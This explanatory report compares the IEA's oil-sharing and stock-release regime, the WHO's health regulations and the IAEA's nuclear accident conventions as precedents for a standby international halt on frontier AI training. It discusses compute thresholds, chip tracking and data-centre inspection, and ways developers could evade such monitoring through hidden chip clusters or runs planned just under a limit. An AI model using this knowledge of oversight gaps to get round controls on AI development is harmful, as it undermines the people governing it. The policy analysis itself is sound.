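# International emergency regimes for oil, health and nuclear accidents as precedents for halting AI training

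## What standby emergency regimes are and what an AI halt would require

A standby regime is an international arrangement whose main powers or duties apply only once an authorized person or body determines that an emergency exists. Between emergencies, it consists of little more than stored goods, telephone numbers, reporting forms and staff who practise. The International Energy Agency (IEA) runs such a regime for oil shortages, the World Health Organization (WHO) for diseases that cross borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear accidents. Each has a record going back decades, which is relevant to whether governments could prepare in a similar way to jointly stop the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

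A standby regime's trigger is the condition for bringing its emergency duties into force. It may be a measurement, such as a percentage fall in oil supply, or a judgement that an official makes after taking advice. Activation is the formal step that puts the duties into effect. A trigger can be met without anyone activating the duties, and governments sometimes act together without relying on the trigger.

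Governments build these arrangements early because it is hard to assemble what a response needs during a crisis. A country that starts buying oil for its reserve during a shortage makes the shortage worse. Agreeing on how to share the burden is also easier beforehand, when no government knows whether it will need help or have to give it, and so a sharing rule looks like insurance. The IEA's own *History of the International Energy Agency* (1994) describes the industrial countries of 1973 as having no workable system for responding to a serious disruption and risking "beggar-my-neighbour" policies, in which each country protects its own supply at the others' expense. The drawback of preparing early is that the terms tend to fit the last crisis better than the next one.

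### The three bodies

The IEA was founded in November 1974, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. It sits within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, and only OECD members can join. It had 23 members in 1994 and has 32 now. China, the world's largest oil importer, is an associate and has none of the emergency duties. The founding treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program (I.E.P. Agreement), requires members to hold emergency reserves equal to at least 90 days of their net oil imports (the 90-day obligation). It also sets up a mandatory oil-sharing system for severe shortages, under which members would have to cut demand and reallocate oil among themselves. In practice they have preferred collective action, a release of emergency stocks that members agree outside the oil-sharing system and that gives each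 government considerable freedom in how it contributes.

The WHO's regime is the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health threats that cross borders. The previous version covered only a few named diseases, so it was of little use when SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread in 2003. Governments adopted the much broader current version in 2005, and nearly every state is a party. The IHR oblige states to maintain disease surveillance and to report serious events to the WHO. The Director-General can then declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and issue temporary, non-binding recommendations on matters such as travel and trade. The WHO cannot open or close a border, or send investigators into a country that refuses them.

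The IAEA has promoted and inspected civil nuclear activities since 1957. It took on its present emergency role in 1986, when its members adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident. The Early Notification Convention requires states to report nuclear accidents that may harm other states. The Assistance Convention sets out how states request and give help after a nuclear accident or radiological emergency. The duty to assist is weaker than the duty to notify, because a state that receives a request must answer promptly but may refuse. More than a hundred states have joined each convention. The IAEA relays information and matches offers of help with requests, but it has no power to shut down a reactor or order an evacuation.

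None of the three organisations can order a government to stop a dangerous activity on its own territory. The strongest emergency duty, the IEA's, is to share oil.

### The parts of a regime

The three regimes differ in subject and strength but share the same components. Each needs a trigger, a decision-maker, and an information duty, meaning a rule about who must tell whom, what, and how soon. Each also relies on stored capacity and trained people, including staff at the contact points, the national offices that must be reachable at all hours to send and receive emergency messages. All three depend on national law, because a treaty binds a state, but an official needs authority under a statute to order an oil company to release its stock.

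| Part | Oil (IEA) | Health (WHO) | Nuclear accidents (IAEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measured supply shortfall for oil sharing; members' judgement for collective action | The Director-General's judgement, against criteria in the IHR | An accident whose radioactive release may harm another state |
| Decision-maker | The IEA's secretariat and its Governing Board of member governments | The Director-General, after expert advice | The state where the accident happens |
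| Information duty | Regular data on oil stocks and flows | Notice to the WHO of events that may become a PHEIC | Notice to the IAEA and to states at risk |
| Stored capacity | Emergency oil reserves | National laboratories, surveillance and response services | Equipment that states offer for use abroad |
| Trained people | National emergency staff and oil-industry experts | National contact points and outbreak specialists | Contact points and radiation specialists |
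| National law | Powers to release stocks and restrain demand | Powers to share health data and control disease | Duties on plant operators to report |

Under the nuclear accident regime, the state that must report an accident is also the one with the most to lose from reporting it.

### What an AI halt would have to stop

An AI halt is a coordinated stop, by several governments, to the training of the most capable AI models. A single company's voluntary pause, like those in 2026, does not count, nor does a stop by one country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without wider enforcement, the next competitor might catch up in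 a couple of years.

An AI halt would stop training, the process that sets the numbers that make up a model. A modern model often has hundreds of billions of these numbers. During training, a computer runs text or other data through the model, measures how far the output misses its target, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The largest training runs, called frontier runs, produce a developer's most capable new models. The size of a run is usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

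Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, sustains about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in training. One such chip would take about 80 years to reach the upper limit, and a thousand would take about a month. Some existing models were trained with more computation than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the upper limit.

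Because training needs so much hardware, most proposals for a halt begin with chips and data centres. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give four reasons: advanced training takes many chips, large numbers of chips are detectable, chips are easy to count, and only a few firms make them. Governments already control access to chips for other purposes. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

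Controlling computing power could become less effective. Barnett and Scher concede that better algorithms may cut the computing power that a dangerous model needs, that developers might spread a run over scattered or untracked chips, and that more countries may learn to make their own. To address small hidden clusters, the draft agreement forbids more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At the speed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level, which seems a comfortable margin, but under three weeks to reach the lower, monitored level. The cap therefore makes the ban much harder to evade than the monitoring, and smaller runs matter more as algorithms improve.

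### Halt readiness

Halt readiness is having the technical, legal and institutional means to carry out an AI halt before deciding whether to have one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, calls its version an "Off Switch". Barnett and Scher, both of MIRI, define it as the infrastructure for shutting down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide if a legitimate authority decides to. It covers AI systems already in use as well as training. MIRI's Malo Bourgon acknowledged to a Canadian parliamentary committee that the phrase misleads some listeners, and explained that building an off switch would not itself shut down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

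MIRI believes the present course of AI development will probably end in human extinction, and it wants a halt that could last decades. Its case for preparing to halt is meant to stand without that belief. Barnett and Scher argue that it "should be uncontroversial" for humanity to be able to stop if it chose to, and MIRI's *Summary* of their paper (2026) adds that the infrastructure could take years to build, so waiting for agreement on the danger would mean starting too late. The point about lead time is strong, and the same reasoning justifies an oil reserve. But "uncontroversial" goes too far, because this kind of readiness means inspectors in data centres and governments tracking private hardware from the first day, whether or not a halt ever follows. Barnett and Scher themselves grant some risk that a government would abuse the system for authoritarian ends.

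*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the components of a halt by how ready they are. "High" means there is no technological hurdle, "medium" means the component needs significant effort before real-world use, and "low" means no working prototype exists. Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres and setting limits on computing power all got "high". Concentrating chips in a small number of registered data centres and defining the AI capabilities that should set off a response got "medium". Chips that report their own location and chips with built-in limits on their use got "low". These are preliminary estimates made in mid-2025 by advocates of a halt, but it is believable that governments could now build the components that rely on paperwork and site visits, but not those that would make monitoring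 cheap and unobtrusive.

The institutional side is less developed. Barnett and Scher list several open questions: who should control an Off Switch, what the chain of command would be, what evidence should trigger it, and whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do so. They also note that plans for an Off Switch still lack a concrete goal. Most of these gaps correspond to the trigger, decision-maker and national law rows in the table above.

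The Off Switch proposal cites the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as precedents, with the caveat that no historical analogy is perfect. Both treaties impose prohibitions that apply all the time. An Off Switch would sit unused until somebody activated it, so the oil, health and nuclear regimes are closer precedents in that respect.

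### Where governments stood in late November 2026

No international regime for an AI halt exists. The closest precedent is a limited set of understandings between the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, but their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026), said the real questions were whether the text defines an "incident" and who the contacts are on each side. A standby regime has to settle the same two matters, its trigger and its contact points. The same article quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely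 for the foreseeable future".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement that mentioned this. VOA also quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to continue them until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Those talks concern the use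 of weapons, so binding rules would not have covered AI training.

### How to judge a standby regime

This report applies four tests to each of the older regimes. The fairest one to begin with is whether the regime activated when events met its own terms, because this holds governments to what they signed and doesn't rely on hindsight. A regime can fail this test by failing to activate when it should or by raising a false alarm. Outsiders can check the figures if the trigger is a measurement, but if it is a judgement, they can only ask what the decision-maker knew at the time and how other informed people read the same facts. Barnett and Scher see both errors as real problems for an Off Switch, since a false alarm would be costly and a late activation, in their view, fatal.

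A regime's response time depends on when measurement starts. The time from the event to the first report, from the report to activation, and from activation to the first barrel delivered or the first team on site can differ greatly, and delays at different stages need different remedies. If an AI training run lasts a few months, a regime has at most roughly that long to act before the model is finished.

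An IEA member breaches a duty if its reserves fall below the required 90 days, but a state that disregards a WHO recommendation is only declining advice, although its neighbours may suffer just as much. A high rate of compliance can also overstate how much the rules achieved, because governments would have done many of the same things without them.

The hardest test is whether the regime changed the outcome, because it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. An oil price may fall after a stock release because of the extra oil, because traders had expected the release, or because a war ended that week. Better evidence usually comes from cases where a government did something burdensome that it had resisted or neglected before the rule existed, such as paying to store oil for decades or reporting an accident it could have kept quiet.

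## The oil-sharing trigger that has stayed unused

Oil sharing was the IEA's original purpose, but its members have never activated the system. If the IEA's secretariat finds that members have lost, or are likely to lose, a set percentage of their oil, the system takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes within days to stop it. Activation has come up in several crises, and in one of them a member asked for it after losing more than the required percentage.

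### Why officials make the finding

During the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, the industrial countries could respond jointly only through the OECD, where any member could block a decision. The IEA's history traces the design of the trigger directly to that experience. The founders treated the first decision as a technical question about oil data and gave it to the secretariat, a staff of international civil servants. Governments kept the power to reverse it afterwards.

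A trigger that needed no vote also suited the kind of crisis the founders had just been through. The embargo had singled out particular countries, including the United States, and a government that voted to send oil to a boycotted ally could expect the exporters to punish it too. Without a vote, no government had to publicly endorse the decision. Étienne Davignon, the Belgian diplomat who chaired the negotiations, called the result "a sort of insurance policy" based on "equal sacrifice for everybody".

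### The triggers and the deadlines

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as members amended it in February 2022, has two triggers for the group and one for a single member:

- If the group loses oil equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption (Article 13), every member must cut its own consumption by 7%, and oil sharing begins.
- If the group loses at least 12% (Article 14), the compulsory cut rises to 10%.
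- If one member loses enough oil to reduce its consumption by more than 7% (Article 17), it absorbs a loss equal to 7% of its consumption and the other members make up the rest.

"Normal" means the average over four recent quarters, with a quarter's delay for collecting the data. Both actual and expected losses count.

Until full emergency data arrive, the secretariat measures the shortfall by starting from an oil industry forecast, estimating the worldwide loss from what governments, diplomats and companies tell it, and assuming that members' supplies fall in the same proportion. Both the forecast and the estimate involve judgement.

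Article 19 then sets a timetable:

1. The secretariat consults oil companies, makes its finding and reports it immediately to the Management Committee, a body of senior officials from member governments.
2. The committee meets within 48 hours to check the data and reports to the Governing Board within another 48.
3. The Board meets within 48 hours of receiving that report, and then has a further 48 hours to stop, limit or delay the measures.
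4. If the Board does none of these, members must put the measures into effect within 15 days.

The stages add up to about 23 days, although the Board can shorten them. Oil may take longer to reach the countries that need it.

The Board can stop a group-wide activation only with 60% of its combined votes, which depend partly on oil consumption, and 68 of the 90 general votes. Each of the 30 countries in the voting table has three general votes, so at least 23 must agree to stop an activation, and any eight can keep it in force. The United States, with 45 of the 190 combined votes, can neither stop an activation nor keep one in force by itself. Stopping an activation for a single member takes 81 general votes, or 27 countries.

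The secretariat might also fail to make a finding. Under Article 21, any member can ask for one, and if the secretariat does not respond within 72 hours, the member can take its case to the Management Committee and then to the Board, where supporters of activation need a majority. A finding by the secretariat therefore matters greatly to a country short of oil, because opponents of activation must then win the votes.

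### Cutting demand

The I.E.P. Agreement's term for the compulsory cut in consumption is demand restraint. Every member must have a programme for it ready at all times, but chooses its own measures. The IEA broadly divides these into persuasion, compulsory rules, and rationing. A government might lower speed limits, let cars with odd and even number plates drive on alternate days, restrict heating, or ration fuel. It may also substitute oil from its reserves for these cuts, provided it holds more than the required minimum.

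A member that fails to cut consumption gains no extra oil, because the sharing formula assumes it has made the cut. Compliance is difficult to establish. The IEA concedes that some measures are vague, that they vary in effectiveness, and that members disagree on whether softer ones, such as publicity campaigns, should count.

### Dividing what is left

For a group-wide loss, Article 7 of the I.E.P. Agreement gives each member a supply right, which is the amount of oil it may have from its own production and its imports:

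supply right = permissible consumption − reserve drawdown obligation

Permissible consumption is normal consumption after the compulsory cut. If the members' permissible consumption adds up to more than the oil available, the formula assumes that they cover the difference from their reserves. Each member's share of this difference, called its reserve drawdown obligation, is proportional to the reserves it must hold. Those reserves depend on net imports, so a heavy importer has a larger share.

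Suppose three countries, A, B and C, normally consume 10, 5 and 5 units of oil a day and have net imports of 4, 4 and 2. The group then loses 2 units a day, or 10% of its consumption, so the 7% cut applies. The cut lowers permissible consumption to 18.6 units, but only 18 units are available. The countries draw the missing 0.6 from their reserves in proportion to their net imports, 4:4:2.

| Units a day | A | B | C | Group |
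|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| Permissible consumption | 9.30 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 18.60 |
| Reserve drawdown obligation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Supply right | 9.06 | 4.41 | 4.53 | 18.00 |
| Oil actually available | 9.80 | 3.50 | 4.70 | 18.00 |
| Gives (−) or receives (+) | −0.74 | +0.91 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

B has lost 30% of its oil, far more than the others. A and C have more oil than their supply rights, so A gives up 0.74 units and C gives up 0.17, and B receives the total of 0.91. B can then consume 4.65 units, which is its supply right of 4.41 plus 0.24 from its reserves. A lost only 2% of its oil, but after sharing it has 9.4% less than normal.

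At this rate the group would use half of its required reserves in about two years. The treaty then obliges the Board to consider stronger measures, including deeper cuts in consumption.

If B alone lost 1 unit, the group would lose only 5%, too little for a group trigger, and Article 8 would apply. B would absorb 0.35 units, which is 7% of its consumption. A and C would provide the other 0.65 in proportion to their consumption, about 0.43 from A and 0.22 from C.

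The US Congress's audit body, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined who would gain from the formula. GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981) gives an example with five countries and a 9% shortage, in which the countries that import all their oil receive some and a large producer resembling the United States gives some up. GAO concluded that the United States would have to divert oil to others in most disruptions and would benefit mainly from an embargo aimed at itself. The State Department disputed part of this, arguing that the United States would owe nothing in some cases without an embargo.

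Oil companies would do most of the sharing. They would first rearrange their own deliveries, and the IEA would then match companies offering spare oil with those that needed it. If that was not enough, governments would order companies to ship oil. The price is supposed to follow comparable commercial sales, but in 1981 GAO found that the system had no comprehensive way to settle price disputes.

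### Sweden's request and the letter of 1980

Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978 during its revolution. By March 1979 the IEA's secretariat judged that the group's overall shortfall was below the 7% trigger but that some members' shortfalls were above it. The Governing Board agreed to cut demand by about 5%, or 2 million barrels a day. This was a political promise by the group, and the IEA later acknowledged that the lack of a binding share for each country had substantially weakened it.

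In May Sweden asked for activation under the single-member trigger. Its shortfall exceeded 7%, but the Board found too little support and sent the case back to the secretariat for further study. The secretariat blamed a severe winter, reduced deliveries from the Soviet Union, technical problems, and Sweden's price controls. Price controls mattered because a company has little reason to sell oil in a country that caps the price below what buyers elsewhere will pay. According to GAO, the secretariat decided that there was no real oil emergency and that the shortage would correct itself if Sweden took steps at home, such as raising its price ceilings. Several oil companies also told the IEA that they would consider helping, and the shortage eased.

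Article 17 has no exception for bad weather or unwise price controls. If a regime should activate when events meet its own terms, Sweden's case counts against this regime. The Board's reluctance is still understandable, because sharing oil with Sweden would have made other countries help pay for its price controls.

A year later, on 2 June 1980, IEA Executive Director Ulf Lantzke supplied the missing exceptions in a letter to member governments, written at the Board's request. The cases he said the founders had meant to cover included export cuts that producers made for political or economic reasons, and interruptions due to war, other hostile acts or major natural disasters. He excluded ordinary market fluctuations, routine operating problems, strikes, and cases where supply would probably recover soon enough to make activation unnecessary. Under the IEA's emergency manual, the secretariat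 must now follow Lantzke's letter.

The exception for an expected recovery gives the secretariat the most discretion. In the first weeks of a crisis, somebody can usually argue that supply will soon return, and the secretariat has to judge that argument before it makes a finding.

### The 1984 decision and the autumn of 1990

The events of 1979 persuaded members that a supply loss below 7% could do serious economic damage. They agreed on a procedure for smaller disruptions in 1981, and on 11 July 1984 they adopted the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM), which put flexible releases of oil stocks at the centre of the response.

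Under CERM, which has no percentage trigger, the Board's chairman calls a meeting after judging that a significant net loss of world oil supply exists or is close. Governments then discuss how much each can release and for how long, and the Board decides on a joint response. Every member must help restore the balance between supply and demand, but some may do so by releasing stocks and others by restraining consumption. The IEA's history acknowledges that this requires a political decision and lacks the "fail-safe" activation of the oil-sharing system. With CERM, members returned to relying on political decisions, which the founders had tried to avoid, though the oil-sharing system remained in force.

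Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The United Nations embargo that followed took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market, and about two-thirds of that loss fell directly on IEA members. A week after the invasion the Board decided it needed neither emergency system, because other producers and existing stocks could cover the loss. It met repeatedly during the autumn and prepared a response, but released no oil until the air war began in January 1991. Meanwhile the average price of members' oil imports rose from $16 a barrel in July to about $34 in October.

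The IEA defended the delay by saying that its job was to replace missing oil, not to control prices. Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, said that members had not faced an actual or imminent shortage at any stage before the January deadline for Iraq's withdrawal. By the IEA's own figures, the shortfall never reached the 7% trigger, so members did not breach the treaty by leaving it unused in 1990. This doesn't explain why they also held back CERM, which they had created partly to prevent economic damage from smaller losses. Their ministers had agreed in December 1980 to act against market pressures that would push up prices, so ignoring price in 1990 was a policy choice that the treaty did not require.

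### Why members never shared oil

One explanation is that ordinary trade already spreads shortages among countries. When companies can send cargoes to whoever pays most, a loss in one place raises prices everywhere and few countries go physically short. Sweden was an exception, but it held its prices down, which gave companies a reason to sell elsewhere. The IEA estimates that spot trade (single sales at the current price) grew perhaps twentyfold between 1974 and the mid-1990s and came to make up most international oil transactions. An embargo on one country is much less effective in such a market, which is probably why members so rarely asked for help. Trade gives less protection against a large loss to the whole group, because it spreads the loss without reducing it.

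The data were also poor. GAO reported that official forecasts overestimated available oil by an average of 4.2% between March 1979 and April 1980. If supply fell from 100 units to 93, a forecast with that error would show about 97, so a 7% loss would look like a 3% loss and the secretariat would have no reason to act. In October 1979 the IEA reported errors "too large to allow meaningful reallocations in an emergency". It later described margins of 2% to 3% as acceptable, though these are still large relative to a 7% trigger. The data improved, but in 1993 the IEA dropped one of its oil questionnaires because the answers were too unreliable to justify the effort.

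The IEA never asked governments to share oil, so nobody knows whether they would have refused, but there are reasons to suspect that some would have. The treaty has no formal penalties for refusal, and the final stage relies on governments ordering companies to send oil abroad while their own voters face restrictions. The United States, the most powerful member, expected to give oil in most cases, and in 1981 its energy secretary called the system a last resort. The secretariat would also have good reason to avoid a finding that governments might defy, since the IEA warns that serious failures by one or more members would weaken the resolve of the rest. Although the founders had protected the finding from a vote, officials could still consider how governments would react.

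The most convincing explanation for why the trigger went unused after 1984 is that members had better tools. A stock release adds oil to the market, whereas sharing takes oil from one member and gives it to another, so a release is much easier to agree on. Members also had plenty to release, as their combined stocks rose from 109 days of net imports in 1975 to 193 days in 1986. In February 1995 the Board agreed that even when a loss reaches the trigger, members would normally try stock releases, demand restraint and other measures before sharing oil. But this explanation doesn't cover 1979, when members had no agreed plan for joint releases. The weak support for Sweden that year probably owed more to its price controls and to other members' worries about supply.

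The IEA maintains that the system is useful even if nobody activates it. A producer may hesitate to embargo one member if it knows that the others will share their oil, and members have a backstop if stock releases run out. The deterrence argument is plausible, but the IEA admits that nobody can verify the effect, and the growth of the open market would also have discouraged embargoes. The backstop exists in law but has not been proven in practice. A better argument is that the system's parts are useful separately. The same treaty created the reserves, the data reporting and the demand restraint programmes, and members have used all of these in crises.

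### Whether the Hormuz crisis met the test

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel began striking Iran, which responded by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz. IEA Executive Director Fatih Birol said about 15 million barrels of crude oil and 5 million barrels of refined products normally pass through the strait each day, and these flows had "all but stopped", according to The Indian Express's *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of emergency oil* (2026).

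IEA countries consume roughly 45 million barrels of oil a day, according to an analyst in ARY News' *IEA to launch largest-ever release of oil reserves* (2026), so the 7% trigger is a loss of about 3.2 million barrels a day and the 12% trigger about 5.4 million. Eastern Eye's *IEA orders record oil reserve release as Hormuz disruption rattles global markets* reported the IEA's estimate of the loss as roughly 15 million barrels a day of crude. That is about 15% of world supply, since the strait's normal flow of 20 million barrels a day is about a fifth of the world's oil. If members' supplies fell in the same proportion, as the secretariat's method assumes, the group was past both triggers.

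That figure does not count replacement oil. Other producers, or pipelines that avoid the strait, would have had to supply about 8 million extra barrels a day to bring the loss under 7%. The net loss to IEA members is not established, and much of the oil that passes through Hormuz normally goes to non-members such as China and India.

Japan is the clearest candidate for the single-member trigger. It imports nearly all its oil, and Eastern Eye reported that about 70% of those imports pass through the strait. Losing a tenth of that flow without replacement would have cut Japan's supplies by about 7%. But Article 17 refers to a loss that reduces consumption by more than 7%, and a country with large reserves can draw on them to maintain consumption. Under that wording, Japan could have lost most of its imports without meeting the test, at least while its reserves lasted.

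The cause of the crisis clearly qualified, since Lantzke's letter covers transport interrupted by war. The letter's exception for an expected recovery could have applied in March, when US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called the disruption a temporary "transit problem" and denied that the world was short of energy. The exception became harder to rely on as the closure continued. The 1995 decision offered another way to avoid activating the trigger, because it requires the secretariat to consider planned stock releases when reporting whether a loss is large enough.

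In the remarks ARY News reported in March, Birol discussed releasing stocks and the need to reopen the strait, but did not mention oil sharing. Seven months later the IEA was still relying on stocks and agreed to speed up the release of about 100 million barrels (Schuler, 2026, *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*). It is not established whether the secretariat considered a formal finding. The group's loss probably reached 7% before counting replacement supplies and stock releases, but under the 1995 policy members would have tried stock releases first anyway.

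### What an AI trigger could measure

For an AI halt, the nearest equivalent to a percentage loss of oil is the amount of computation in a training run, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit. Inspectors can estimate it before training finishes from the number of chips and the length of the run. They could also count chips outside registered data centres, which might reveal a hidden project but would give little indication of how dangerous it is. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but they require a model that is at least partly trained. A serious incident involving an AI system is stronger evidence still, but it comes latest.

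Any of these measures can miss an emergency. GAO found that world oil prices rose by 160% in the 1979 crisis, although the shortage never reached the 7% trigger. Much of the harm came from buyers' fear of a shortage, which the trigger didn't measure. A limit on computation has a similar weakness, because computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. With better algorithms, a developer might train a dangerous model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a tenth of the level that the draft agreement bans. The run would still need approval, so whoever reviewed it would have to judge whether it was dangerous.

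Data errors would matter as much as they did for oil. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has, but not how heavily it uses them, could misjudge the size of a training run by far more than 4%. The developer would also know the threshold and could plan a run to finish just under it. A lower threshold would reduce this risk but would cover many harmless runs, and governments that repeatedly halted work for no good reason might stop responding to the trigger.

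Governments could combine an automatic threshold with a flexible procedure for declaring emergencies that fall below it. The IEA's members did this in 1984, and by 1995 they had agreed to try the flexible procedure first, even when a loss was large enough to set off the automatic one. If governments wanted an AI trigger to remain automatic, they would have to agree beforehand on the cases in which nobody may waive it, including those where a developer promises that the problem will soon be over.

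## Six coordinated oil releases, from the Gulf War to the Hormuz crisis

IEA members never used the oil-sharing system, but they released emergency stocks together six times. These collective actions show how governments behave when an emergency regime lets them decide whether to release stocks, how much and when.

### How members agree on a release

Before the Governing Board meets, the secretariat estimates how much oil the market has lost, how long the loss may last, and how much other producers could add. It then consults governments and suggests a total amount to release. In March 2026 the 32 members agreed unanimously to a release after one extraordinary meeting, according to MLex's *IEA countries to release record 400 million barrels of oil* (2026).

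Members normally divide the total roughly in proportion to their oil consumption, but individual pledges can differ from this. In 2026 the United States pledged 172 million barrels, or 43% of the 400 million announced, which is close to its share of members' consumption. Japan pledged about 80 million, a fifth of the total, although it uses less than a tenth of members' oil.

A government that owns oil reserves, directly or through an agency, can sell or lend the oil to refiners. Other governments require companies to hold reserves, and contribute by lowering the required minimum. The companies may then sell the difference, but they don't have to, so a pledge of company reserves is less certain to put more oil on the market. Some producing countries promise extra output instead.

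Each member also sets its own timetable. The 2026 release had a common total, but the members could deliver their shares on different schedules. Stocks would reach the market over a period "appropriate to the national circumstances" of each country, according to the announcement reported in Hydrocarbon Engineering's *IEA member countries to carry out largest ever oil stock release* (2026).

| Collective action | Cause | Pledged (barrels) | Delivered (barrels) | Days from shock to decision |
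|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the Gulf War | 2.5 million a day, including some fuel saving | Total not established; the US sold about 17 million | 162 |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million | Total not established; the US sold about 11 million from its reserve | 4 |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million | Total not established; the US sold about 31 million | About 126 |
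| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million | 182.7 million, together with the April action | 5 |
| April 2022 | Continued disruption from the same war | 120 million | Included in the figure above | 36 |
| March 2026 | War with Iran and the closure of Hormuz | 400 million, later 426 million | 349 million by early November | 11 |

The procedure was much the same each time, but members took less than two weeks to act in three cases and more than four months in two others. In 1990 they were waiting for a physical shortage. In 2011 they hoped that other producers would replace Libya's oil, and acted two weeks after OPEC, the exporters' cartel, failed to agree on a production increase. How quickly members act seems to depend mainly on what governments think the reserve is for.

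Deliveries can fall short even when a government offers the oil it promised. In 1991 the United States put almost 34 million barrels up for sale but sold only about half because prices had collapsed and refiners had little need for more.

### From the March pledge to the autumn diesel shortage

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. On 10 March, energy ministers from the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies met at the IEA's headquarters to prepare a release of oil reserves. When the IEA (2026) announced the release the next day, exports through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen to less than a tenth of their pre-war level. An EU diplomat said that "pressure came mainly from the US government", according to Business Day's *IEA members agree to record strategic oil reserve release to tame prices* (2026).

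European governments were under less strain. The European Commission said it saw no risk to security of supply at that point, and the EU's oil coordination group welcomed the "voluntary nature and timing flexibility" of the release, according to Rigzone's *IEA Expects Quick Release of Asia Pacific Oil Stocks*. This flexibility probably made unanimity easier to reach, since a government that doubted the need for a release could vote for it and deliver later.

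By 15 March, members had submitted plans to release about 412 million barrels, according to the IEA (2026). Members in Asia and Oceania were to release oil immediately, and those in the Americas and Europe from the end of March. A later country list from the IEA (2026) totaled 426 million barrels. The Americas pledged about 200 million, Europe 118 million, and Asia and Oceania 109 million. The G7 countries accounted for 78% of the total. Two members, Slovakia and Switzerland, are not on the list.

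About 280 million of the pledged barrels were to come from public stocks and 119 million from industry stocks, a total of 399 million. The other 28 million were new production, almost all of it Canadian, and they account for the extra 26 million barrels. The pledges comprised 301 million barrels of crude oil and only 125 million of refined products such as diesel, a mix that became a problem in the autumn.

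By 3 October members had released about 325 million barrels, an average of 1.6 million a day since the decision. Crude exports from the Gulf had partly recovered, but exports of refined products had not. Schuler reported that the Middle East shipped 1.9 million barrels of refined products a day in September, compared with 4.7 million before the war. Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries reduced supplies further, and diesel prices reached records in many markets.

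President Trump then threatened to ban US diesel exports unless other G7 countries put more diesel on the market, according to Al-Monitor's *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (2026). On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel over four months, with a large amount of diesel in the first 20 days. Its members also agreed not to ban diesel exports to one another. The Straits Times' *325 million barrels of oil from strategic reserves released* noted that the G7 did not say whether the 100 million barrels included the rest of the March pledge.

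Most of the oil in the G7 deal probably came from the March commitments. Subtracting the 325 million barrels already released from the 426 million on the country list leaves 101 million. On 7 October the IEA said that completing the earlier releases would bring about 100 million barrels to market, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). EU governments also saw the deal as the completion of their March commitments, as Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten* reported. The deal mainly brought deliveries forward and gave priority to diesel.

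The Governing Board met on 15 October and promised more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible. Reuters had reported a French proposal for 50 million barrels, and Washington told other members that their plans were not enough to contain fuel prices, according to Dnews (2026). The Board also confirmed that some members had released more than they pledged and that others intended to (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026).

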